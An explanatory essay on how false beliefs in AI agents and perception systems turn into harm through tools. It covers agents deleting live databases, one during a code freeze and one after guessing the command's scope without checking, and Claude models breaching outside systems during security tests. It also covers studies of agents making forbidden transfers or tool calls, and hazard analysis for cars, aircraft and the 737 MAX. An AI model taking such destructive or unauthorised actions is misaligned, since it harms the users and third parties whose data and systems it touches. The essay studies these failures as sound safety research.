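When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. This false belief is about what a command affects rather than what a database contains, as in the `orders_2` example, but either would make a destructive command look harmless. The explanation is weak evidence that the agent believed this, because the model wrote it afterwards, and a language model can give a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason contributed to it.

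In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the same deletion through the API, the interface for other programs, took effect at once. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so under the website's rule the same wrong guess would have done him very little harm. In the invented figures above, an undo period might reduce the harm of a wrong deletion from 9,999 to 99. The threshold would then fall to 0.99, and a belief of 0.99 would be just enough to act on. Railway later recovered all the data and gave API deletions the same 48 hours. Crane blames Railway and Cursor, while Abdelwahab puts more weight on how agents behave, but they agree on the command and its immediate effect.

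Three months later, a false statement about a database reached the software by another route. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) concerns a developer who had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal web project. On 28 July, while using a tool called Prisma to repair the database's schema, the plan of its tables, the agent ran a command that compares two versions of a schema. The command needs a shadow database, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* defines as a second, temporary database. Prisma normally creates and deletes it automatically, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address. The agent entered the address of the live database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes whatever it finds at that address at the start of every run, without asking.

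Prisma dropped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of plans. The losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with the site's users and their reviews, according to the Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Prisma did not rebuild two of the tables because the old plans did not include them. A few minutes later the agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site.

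Prisma treated the database as disposable because of the field its address was in. In the opening, Antipov attributes the loss to the agent mistaking the live system for a temporary one, but the agent may have known that the database was live without knowing that the command would wipe it. If so, a chat test would have missed the problem, because the agent would have correctly answered that the database was live. People make this mistake too. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's help forum that mentions no agent, describes the same command, the same wrong address and the loss of every table.

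Madden concludes that such losses are failures of tools, not agents. Madden works for Prisma, which was promoting a new version without shadow databases, but the forum post supports the argument for this command. In another of Madden's cases, an agent that had to change one field in a schema dropped 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed at the live database, and the tool did not check which database it was about to alter. The false premise was in a file, as in the `orders_2` example.

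*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post by the developer Alexey Grigorev on the blog alexeyondata, describes the closest match to that example. Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with an agent's help when the agent ran a command in Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. The command wiped the infrastructure behind a different site, the course platform DataTalks.Club. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a set-up mistake that gave the automation a wrong picture of what was real and what was safe to delete, so it erased the live system instead of the duplicates. The deletion would have been correct if that picture had been true.

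An AI agent can wrongly delete a database without holding a false belief. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) presents this as a breach of the freeze, which an agent could commit even if it had correctly identified the database. The deletion alone may not show whether an agent disobeyed an instruction or mistook one database for another.

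### Tests that reached the real world

Companies also test whether models can break into computer systems. A model that believes its target is part of the exercise does no harm in a sealed network, but the same belief can lead it to attack a stranger's system if the test machine has internet access. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the model might have reached the internet. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It came to light in August, when the company was preparing transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models.

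The setting makes it plausible that the models mistook real systems for practice targets, but access alone doesn't show what they believed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had the same difficulty when an agent took real-world action during one of its tests. The institute could not say with certainty when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario, and described its findings so far as mixed. A developer with only a chat log and an empty database is much less likely to settle the question than AISI, which ran the test itself.

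Clear cases of the reverse, an agent that takes a simulation for reality, are harder to find. One candidate comes from Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs in which models run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, treated the continuing fee of $2 a day as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The e-mail tool was part of the simulation, so the report went nowhere. With a real e-mail account and the same belief, the model would have sent the FBI a false report. It is doubtful whether this counts as mistaking a simulation for reality, however, because the model had not been told that the business was simulated, and its clearer mistake was treating the fee as a crime.

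### How agents come to hold false beliefs

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty by freezing an agent's context just before a mistake, which preserves exactly the evidence it had. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *MIRAGE-Bench* with agents that worked on websites, office software and program code. They looked for actions that conflicted with the agent's instructions, its earlier steps or what was on the screen.

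In one of their cases, an agent had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a conversation with Mark, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's conversation. The agent assumed the click had worked despite what the screen showed, and sent Mark's password to Mike. If the message had been a greeting, the same false belief would have caused only brief confusion.

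The models chose an action of this kind in about 26% to 44% of the frozen situations. The researchers picked situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these are not everyday error rates. The grader was another language model, which agreed with human graders about three-quarters of the time. The differences between situations are more informative than the overall rates. Advertisements and pop-up notices almost never fooled most models, but when the user had asked for something impossible, most models acted as though it were possible in 40% to 65% of cases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on conversation causes this, since it encourages a model to supply a plausible continuation when information is missing. If that is right, an agent told to delete a test copy that does not exist might choose the database that most resembles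 one.

A tool's result can also replace a true belief with a false one. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses tools such as an object detector and a text reader to answer questions about pictures. They asked the model for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's result corrected a wrong answer in 11.8% of the calls and made a right answer wrong in 9.9%.

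Some of the spoiled answers came from tools that worked properly, so the researchers also had a second model judge whether the tool's output was correct in a sample of calls. In 309 cases, the first model had been right before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The first model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases, or 14%. This figure is rough because two rounds of judging disagreed about more than a third of the sample.

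In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues removed that uncertainty by planting the error. They took pictures known to contain a certain object and inserted a false report that the detector had not found it. On average, the probability the model assigned to the object being visible fell from 0.993 to 0.142. It fell only to 0.461 when the instructions warned the model to distrust tool results that contradicted the picture. The effect is much larger than the 14% would suggest, perhaps because the planted report directly contradicted the right answer, while many ordinary tool errors have little bearing on the question. This model could look at the picture again, but an agent that reads a false note about `orders_2` may have nothing to compare it with unless it opens the database.

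### The same prompts with and without tools

Yu and colleagues gave two models the same prompts and rules with and without tools, whereas the picture experiment changed the evidence and kept the output the same. The test used a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. In one version, the models could only reply in words. In the other two, they could make transfers, and the bank blocked forbidden transfers in one version and let them through in the other. The researchers wrote 250 prompts and ran each in all three versions with both models, for 1,500 cases in total.

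The table compares unsafe advice in the version without tools with forbidden transfers, attempted or completed, in the versions with them.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1, words only | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, words only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
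| Claims an administrator's authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Presented as an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000. The model without tools refused and cited the limit. With tools, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice, which the second rule forbids.

The paper's summary overstates the contrast. It says both models complied perfectly in text, but Mistral gave unsafe advice in up to 18% of cases. For emergencies, Mistral's rate was the same with and without tools. A model without tools also cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the rise from zero to 85% in forbidden transfers is partly true by definition, and the comparison with unsafe advice is fairer. The paper also emphasizes the gap between attempted and completed transfers. On the arithmetic prompts, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of 100 cases and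 completed one in 41%. If the bank blocked transfers in half of the 100 cases, a model that attempted them equally often whether or not they were blocked would produce the same figures.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Mistral 7B is also very small, so the percentages can't show how often current agents would break the rules. The Llama result is still hard to dismiss, because the model never recommended breaking the rules when it could only reply in words, but broke them in most of the plain requests when it had a transfer tool. The tool changed the model's decision as well as the size of its effect. This complicates the comparison of the five `orders_2` agents, which was based on the assumption that each would form the same belief and apply it sensibly to its own tool.

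Newer models can also refuse a request in words after acting on it in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in February 2026. The simulated tasks came from six regulated fields such as medicine and finance, and most involved attempts to talk the model into a forbidden action, usually access to restricted data. The results cover 17,420 runs. Even with instructions to check that each action was authorised, models made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final answer in 219 runs, about one in twenty of the runs with those instructions and a forbidden request.

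The researchers scored the answer that came after all the tool calls, so in some of these refusals the model may have already fetched the records, recognised what they were and declined to pass them on. Such a refusal still protects someone if the tool only reads data, but it comes too late if the tool has already deleted something. Blocking the forbidden calls made no detectable difference to how often the models attempted them, though it did reduce the private information in their answers. How well permission rules for tools work is therefore a separate question from how often agents attempt forbidden calls.

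### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested the same false belief with different sets of tools. Yu and colleagues varied the tools, but their models had the correct rules and a correct statement of the limit. Liu and colleagues planted a false report, but the model could only use it to answer a question. Cartagena and Teixeira compared words with actions within the same run and had no version without tools.

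The techniques for a combined experiment already exist. Researchers could set up 200 work sessions in a simulated company and freeze each one, as Zhang and colleagues did, just after the agent reads the note about `orders_2`. The note would have three versions, one describing the database as a disposable copy, one describing it as live and one giving no status. Each version of each session would then continue once with each of the five interfaces from the earlier table, which makes 200 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 runs for each model. The agent's evidence is the same whatever the database contains, so researchers could score every action both as if the data were real and as if they were disposable, without running anything twice.

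All five agents would need the same task, one that gives each of them a reason to act. A request to free disk space would prompt a deletion but probably not a backup. "Get `orders_2` ready for the move to the new server" might work for all five, since preparing for a move can involve clearing out old data, backing it up, dealing with alarms or sending a sample to the contractor who runs the new machine.

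The researchers would also have to check that the belief stayed the same. They could copy each session before the tools appear and again after, and ask the model in each copy how likely it is that `orders_2` is disposable. Asking in a copy would keep the question from influencing the run itself. If the answers match across the five interfaces and the damage differs, the difference must come from what the agents did with the belief. If the answers differ, the tools have altered the belief, as a delete command might by suggesting that there is something to delete.

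Another variation would add a clue that the note is wrong, such as an order that arrived a minute ago. An agent that considered how much harm its mistakes could do would look for such clues more often before deleting the database than before answering a question about it. If agents check equally often in both cases, it would help to teach them which of their tools are dangerous, as well as to give them better notes.

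The hardest problem, which AISI ran into, is that an agent may take the whole experiment for a test and regard every database in it as disposable, whatever the note says. The note that describes `orders_2` as live gives some protection against this. If agents delete the database about as often after reading that note as after reading the false one, the planted belief is not causing the deletions.

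## Measuring a perception error by what it causes

The proposed experiment with `orders_2` would score a false belief by what each agent does because of it. Tests of perception in cars and aircraft usually compare the system's list of objects with the true list and count the differences, regardless of what the machine would have done as a result.

### Equal recall, unequal danger

The usual scores are accuracy (the share of all answers that are right), precision (the share of reported objects that really exist) and recall (the share of real objects that the system reports). None of these scores depends on what uses the system's output. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall exactly as much as missing a car 10 metres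 ahead on a collision course.

Suppose two detectors each find 900 of the 1,000 vehicles in a test, so both have a recall of 0.9. Detector A misses 98 parked cars at the kerb and 2 vehicles in the car's path. Detector B misses 60 parked cars and 40 vehicles in the path. If one in 20 misses in the path leads to a collision and the other misses do no harm, A's errors cause 0.1 collisions on average and B's cause 2.

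Now suppose a second function uses the same detections to find free parking spaces. Every missed parked car looks like a free space, so the function offers drivers 98 taken spaces with A, the better detector for braking, and only 60 with B.

### From missed frames to a crash

Salay and colleagues' answer is to count only the errors that fit a hazardous misperception pattern, such as the lapse over several frames that sends a left-turning car into oncoming traffic. Salay and colleagues work through the case of a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second:

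1. Simulation shows that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, at the worst moment, is enough to cause a collision. That is 5 frames.
2. Tracking software between the detector and the planner remembers the vehicle until the detector has missed it in 9 frames in a row.
3. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a crash.

They then measured how often the detector missed the vehicle ahead, ignoring its other mistakes. It missed the vehicle in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raised these figures to 6.7% and 11%. At these higher rates, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more during the longest approach, which lasts 55 frames, is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones, or about 1 in 10,000 overall.

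That would be far too high for a real car. If the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as the paper cautiously assumes, that rate allows a crash every 5,000 km. Almost nine-tenths of the estimated risk comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles there. The margin is wide because there were only 67 crowded frames, so the result is a reason to collect more of them, not evidence that the detector is worse in crowds.

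The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness, which Salay and colleagues acknowledge. A detector that misses an oddly shaped car once will probably miss it again in the next frame. If the detector never registers one vehicle in twenty but detects all the others, the miss rate per frame is the same. One approach in twenty would then be hazardous, about 500 times the estimate.

The figure of 14 misses also applies only to this particular car. If its tracker dropped a vehicle after 3 missed frames, 8 misses would be enough. A developer who replaces the detector only has to remeasure the miss rates on the same test frames, but changing the tracker or the brakes means working out a new pattern of misses.

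### Comparing plans

Another approach is to run the planner and check whether the error changes its output. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant if it changes the planner's safety decision, which is a yes-or-no test. Planner-centred metrics measure how much the error changes the planner's output.

The best known is the planning KL-divergence, or PKL, from Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. A planner that has learned from recorded human driving processes the same scene twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each time it produces probabilities for where the car will be at each moment of the next few seconds. If p(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects and q(x) is the probability given the detected ones, the divergence at one moment is

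divergence = sum over all x of p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

PKL adds this up over the moments, so a perfect detector scores 0. Suppose there are only two outcomes, stopping and driving on. A pedestrian is crossing, and with the true objects the planner stops with probability 0.9. The detector misses the pedestrian, and the probability falls to 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Now suppose the road is clear and a ghost pedestrian raises the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.9. The divergence is again about 1.76, because PKL measures how far the plan moves and not how much harm the change does.

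PKL picks up differences that ordinary scores hide. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared it with mean average precision, a standard detection score on which higher is better. Between the car standing still and moving at the lowest speeds, one detector's average precision barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.51, but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. The two scores broadly agreed over the whole dataset. Average precision may therefore be enough to identify a poor detector without showing where a good one is dangerous.

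Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that PKL considers only the planner's output. In one of their scenes, false objects near the car hardly changed its path, so PKL barely changed, but they greatly changed the costs that the planner assigned to its options. Oboril and colleagues' definition would not count this error. It may still be worth knowing about, because one more small error could then change the planner's decision.

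### Following an error to its cost

These metrics compare decisions at a single moment, but a machine's command changes its situation and therefore what it perceives next. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) trace the error's effects through this closed loop.

They illustrate the idea with a controller that balances a pole. The pole leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to one side. If the perception system estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes the pole back towards upright. If it estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pole keeps falling. The two errors are the same size, and ordinary training penalises them equally, but the second is more dangerous.

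The risk function ρ(s, e) puts a number on this. It is the total future cost to expect if the true state is s, the system makes error e now, and its later errors follow their usual pattern. A cautious designer can average over only the worst outcomes instead of all of them. Corso and colleagues use the function in two ways. They add it to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, e)

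Here λ sets how much the risk counts. The network then learns to make its unavoidable errors in the safer direction. With this change, the pole stayed within its limits for an average of 492 out of a possible 500 steps, up from 234.

They also collect more training data in the states where an error matters most:

weight(s) = highest ρ(s, e) for any error − ρ(s, 0)

A state in which a crash is certain gets almost no weight, since perfect perception would not prevent it.

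Corso and colleagues' main test used a simulated aircraft with a camera that looks for other aircraft. When it detects one, a controller can order a climb or a descent. The weights were highest where there was just enough time left to avoid a collision, so the new training images concentrated on those moments. The team then simulated 1,000 encounters that would each end in a near mid-air collision (within 50 metres vertically and 100 horizontally) if neither aircraft reacted. The new training images alone cut near collisions by 33%, and combining them with the new training loss cut near collisions by 37%.

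On an ordinary test with intruders placed at random, recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision from 0.78 to 0.79. Anyone comparing the two networks on those figures would have judged them equal. The encounters were simple, with both aircraft flying straight until the controller acted, so the 37% may not hold in real traffic.

The design also assumes that false detections waste time but add no risk of collision. That is reasonable with two aircraft in an empty sky, but in busy airspace a needless climb can bring an aircraft close to a third one. Boeing recognised this danger for false terrain warnings when it rated altimeter faults.

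### Risk to which consumer?

Corso and colleagues' assumption is a form of Oboril and colleagues' division between errors that overstate the risk and errors that understate it. Overstating the risk seems safer, and some models leave it out. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a car that can have an accident only while a real hazard requires it to brake. The car may overlook the hazard, detect it late or fail to deal with it, but it cannot crash by braking for a hazard that isn't there.

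On a real road, a false alarm can cause a collision. Oboril and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later model, calculated when one would cause a serious collision on a motorway. At 130 km/h, the car would have to brake hard for about a second with another vehicle less than 20 metres behind. They judged this rare enough to leave out of their estimate for German motorways. That may be right for motorways, but it depends on how closely people follow each other there, so it may not hold elsewhere.

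The labels also hold for only one consumer at a time, as the braking and overtaking functions showed earlier. In a warehouse, for example, one camera system might serve both a robot cart and an alarm that protects people who work alone. The cart may drive down an aisle only when the aisle is empty. The alarm sends help when the attendant who should be in the aisle is missing, in case they have collapsed out of sight. If the camera system registers the aisle as empty while the attendant is standing there, it understates the risk for the cart, which may run the attendant over. The same error overstates the risk for the alarm, which sends out a rescue team unnecessarily.

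The two-consumer condition applies here too, and it undermines a common precaution. If the developers make the camera system more likely to report a person, the cart becomes safer. But the system will then sometimes mistake a stack of boxes for the attendant, so the alarm will stay silent when the attendant is lying behind a shelf. A test report that uses these labels should therefore name the consumer each label applies to.

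### One metric per planner, or one for all

If the danger of a perception error depends on the consumer, developers could test the two parts of the system together. Hoss and colleagues write that developers can inject perception errors into a simulated car to find out which ones are critical, but would have to repeat the work after even a minor update to the planner. This makes the method unworkable for software that changes all the time.

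Their review covers several reusable substitutes. The simplest gives an error more weight if it occurs directly in front of the car. A more careful one replaces the real planner with formal rules for safe driving, and flags an error if the rules would allow an action in the perceived scene that they would forbid in the true one. The result holds for any planner that obeys the rules. However, the test misses an error that causes a needless stop, unless the rules treat braking as unsafe in the true scene.

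Kaul and colleagues' metrics also use only the physics of braking, without a planner. For a ghost, they calculate the braking needed to avoid hitting it and add this up over the time the ghost lasts. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking needed at any moment. For example, if a car is closing at 10 m/s on an object 23 metres ahead and takes 0.3 seconds to react, 20 metres remain when it starts to brake. It must then brake at 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s².

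On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, one system produced 40,172 ghost cars and another 36,239. The system with fewer ghosts would have caused about 50% more needless braking, because its ghosts lasted longer. So a general metric can already correct a misleading count of errors. *EPSM* (2025), a combined safety score for detecting objects and lanes, also identified critical errors that precision and recall had missed.

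Kaul and colleagues' metrics don't use a map or the self-driving car's planned route. Of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes, about 90% were not in the self-driving car's path, and half of these were more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors worth a closer look, not as a substitute for testing the whole car.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham and Ho, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for consumer-specific metrics. Pham and Ho ran the same detector on the same images at low and high resolution, passed both sets of detections to a consumer, and checked which set led to the better decision. Higher resolution usually finds more objects, but across their datasets and consumers, it made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of the cases where it made any difference. In one frame, the high-resolution run found a bus that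 the low-resolution run had missed, but the system placed the bus in the car's path when it was beside the car, so the car braked hard unnecessarily.

Two of the consumers, a braking controller and a learned planner, used the same nuScenes images. Changing the resolution affected both in 79 frames, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other. Whether a change helped the braking controller therefore did not predict whether it helped the planner. In a different dataset, changing the resolution altered one published planner's safety score in 45 of 1,440 situations and another's in only 5.

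General metrics predicted these effects poorly. Pham and Ho tried four measures of improved detection, one of which gave more weight to risky objects. The measures gave the wrong direction for the effect in 25% to 33% of the frames that affected the braking controller and in about half of those that affected the learned planner.

The planner was scored by its distance from the path a human driver had taken, so a "harmed" decision was less humanlike but not necessarily dangerous. Each comparison also covered only one decision. When Pham and Ho let a simulated car drive on for eight seconds, the long-run effect matched the single-step effect in 57% of 70 cases, too close to chance to show that one predicts the other. The study is good evidence that an error's effect depends on the consumer, but weaker evidence about crashes.

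*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) offers some support for reusable tests. It compared scores from recorded drives with results from simulations in which the car's actions had consequences. A formula combining only three scores ranked eight driving systems in nearly the same order as the simulations did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though eight is a small sample. The scores also rate the path that the whole system plans, so they reflect how the system uses its perception output, which a score for perception alone does not.

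### One perception model in many products

A company that sells a camera system to makers of cars, warehouse carts and alarms cannot test it with every planner, and may not know who its customers will be. Hoss and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, provides for a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops before knowing the rest of the vehicle. They also discuss contracts between perception and planning that specify the assumptions and guarantees of each.

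Such a contract could be based on Salay and colleagues' method. If a buyer calculates that its car can tolerate 13 missed frames on the approach to a stopped vehicle, the supplier would measure how often its detector misses more than that. A buyer with a faster car would set a lower limit. Both buyers could calculate how often the detector exceeds their limits from a record of every error in the test, with its position, direction and duration, but not from an average recall of 0.9.

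Repeating the tests may also take less effort than Hoss and colleagues feared. Pham and Ho store the detections, so anyone can pass them to a new planner without running the detector again. For the simulated aircraft, Corso and colleagues needed less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor to calculate the costs behind their risk function, while training the network took about 11 hours. Their controller had only five variables, far fewer than a car's planner, but the comparison suggests that retraining perception for each consumer takes more computing time than scoring it for each one.

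Buyers may not want to show a supplier how their planner works, and they may not need to, because the supplier can learn a lot by sending the planner test scenes. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, insert an imaginary object in one place after another and record where it would change the planner's action. They use the resulting map to direct a camera's attention while the car is driving, but it could also be used to weight errors in a test. For a braking controller, the map is a corridor ahead of the car that changes with the car's speed and path. The map is empty when the car is already braking as hard as it can, because another obstacle would not change the controller's action.

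Whether one model can serve several systems well depends on how much their needs overlap. Pham and Ho prove that no single order of priority is best for two systems whose rankings of the useful improvements differ. They also measured the loss from a compromise by allowing high resolution on only 531 of 2,655 frames. The best choice of frames for the learned planner captured at most 7% to 23% of the possible gain for the braking controller, depending on how the system estimated distances. Far fewer than 531 frames mattered to the braking controller, so a selection that covered those first could still capture about 90% of the planner's gain.

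A supplier that knows both the planner and the braking controller use its model could therefore tune it for the braking controller first and lose little. If it tuned the model only for the planner, most of the braking controller's errors would remain, and the planner's scores would not show them.

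## How hazard analysis should treat a shared error

A supplier can test its perception model against a planner and a braking controller only if somebody knows that both use it. Hazard analysis is meant to find such connections before an accident. Each of its main methods starts from a part, a function, a connection between parts, or a command, and the starting point affects whether engineers see all the effects of one false value together.

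### Where each method starts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, the likely causes and the effects on the system. A common variant adds the severity and probability of each effect. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives the example of a valve that can stick closed, which cuts off the water and is rated catastrophic, or stick open, which causes a false trip and is rated marginal. A sensor that reads too high would get its own entry, which could list the effect on every component that uses the reading. FMEA therefore suits shared errors quite well when a part has failed. But Thomas points out that many accidents happen even though every part works as specified.

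The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, was probably such a case. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, explain that sensors in the lander's legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody put it in the software requirements. The software registered a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data on its way down. If the account is right, the sensors and the software worked as specified, and an FMEA that covered only broken parts would not have listed the error.

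In a functional hazard assessment, engineers consider what would happen if each function stopped working or operated when it shouldn't, and rate the result, as Boeing did for altimeter faults. The method covers causes that nobody has thought of, because the rating depends only on the effect. For the same reason, it tends to split a shared error across functions. The false height reading on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, would come up separately under engine thrust, the landing-gear warning and the autopilot.

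A failure-propagation calculus follows errors along the connections between parts. In the version that Malcolm Wallace of the University of York published in 2005, engineers write rules for how each component changes the type of failure that reaches it. A wrong value may pass through unchanged, or it may turn into a missing, late or unwanted output. On Schiaparelli, a wrong angle became a wrong height and then an unwanted command to stop the engines, while the filter on Hakuto-R turned a correct height into a missing one. A component that waits for three matching readings removes a brief false reading but delays a true one. A program applies the rules across the whole system until the results stop changing. Engineers can therefore predict that one faulty sensor will cause an error of commission in one component that uses its readings and an error of omission in another, but they can't use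 the calculus to predict whether either error will hurt anyone.

STPA goes command by command. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw the controllers (which may be people), their commands and the feedback they receive. For each command, they look for four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

1. The controller does not give it.
2. The controller gives it.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
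4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas describe this list as provably complete. Each unsafe control action must include the context that makes it unsafe, such as "the computer shuts down the engines while the lander is in the air". The context must be the true situation, not the controller's belief about it. Analysts consider beliefs only in the last step, when they look for the causes of each unsafe command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, traces the Mars Polar Lander's engine shutdown to a false belief that it was on the ground, then to the touchdown signal, then to the vibration of the legs. An analyst can follow this path without assuming that any part has failed.

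### The 737 MAX: one more consumer

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both, the left sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, read much too high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a review by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, reports that the left sensor read about 20 degrees more than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees more on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

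On older 737s, a false high angle mainly produces warnings. The captain's control column shakes to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display stop matching those on the first officer's. All of this happened on the MAX too, but another system on the MAX also used the false value. The MAX's larger engines sit higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel too light at steep angles, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The previous generation, the 737 NG, has no MCAS, as the FAA (2021) notes in its review of the MAX.

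In the original design, a high reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes.

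In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing simulated MCAS operating when it shouldn't by moving the stabiliser in a flight simulator at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, trim against it and, if it continued, switch off the electric trim.

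Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not simulate a false angle of attack, so the test pilots never had to deal with a moving stabiliser while the column shook and alerts warned of mismatched speeds and altitudes. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to MCAS, whatever the cause. Functional assessments usually set the cause aside, but here that left the sensor error's other effects out of the tests. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety analysis had evaluated how the combined alerts might affect the pilots. It reviewed only the parts of that analysis on stabiliser trim, so another Boeing document may have listed the sensor's effects together.

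None of the three crews who met the fault responded as Boeing had assumed. One crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash, with the same 20-degree error. They worked through three checklists, switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return, then switched it off and left it off. The column shook for the whole flight, but they landed safely. Once the trim was off, the false value could produce only warnings, much as on an older 737. The two Lion Air flights come close to comparing the same error with and without one of the systems that used it, although the crews were different. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. MCAS pushed the nose down again after the electric trim came back on.

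The repair changed how the error propagates. A bent or miscalibrated sensor sends a wrong reading marked as valid, whereas a short circuit in the sensor's wiring makes the aircraft's computer mark the reading as invalid. The original MCAS turned the wrong reading into an unwanted command. The new software compares both sensors and blocks MCAS from acting when their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, so the same error now leads to a missing command. If the aircraft is close to a stall then, the column will feel lighter than the regulations allow, which is far less dangerous than an unwanted dive.

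### A worker in an "empty" aisle

Suppose a camera model reports whether a warehouse aisle is empty, and four controllers from different suppliers use its output. A robot cart drives at full speed if the aisle is empty and slows down if someone is there. In a fire, a roller door closes to contain the smoke and an extinguisher floods the aisle with gas, but only if the aisle is empty. If someone is there, an evacuation alarm sounds in the aisle until they have left.

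The table below covers a fire in which a worker kneels behind a pallet and the camera model outputs "empty". A dash means the error does not lead to that type of unsafe command.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the robot | It passes the worker at full speed | – | It slows too late to avoid the worker | It speeds up while the worker is still there |
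| Close the door | – | It shuts the worker in with the fire | It closes before the worker is out | It keeps closing when the worker steps under it |
| Release the gas | – | It suffocates the worker | It starts before the worker is out | It keeps flowing after someone runs in to help |
| Sound the alarm | The worker gets no warning | – | It starts after smoke has filled the aisle | It stops before the worker finds the exit |

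Timing partly determines which column an error falls in. If the belief is false throughout, the system gives a wrong command or withholds the right one. If the camera takes several seconds to detect the worker, the right command comes too late. If it loses a worker it had detected, the alarm stops too soon.

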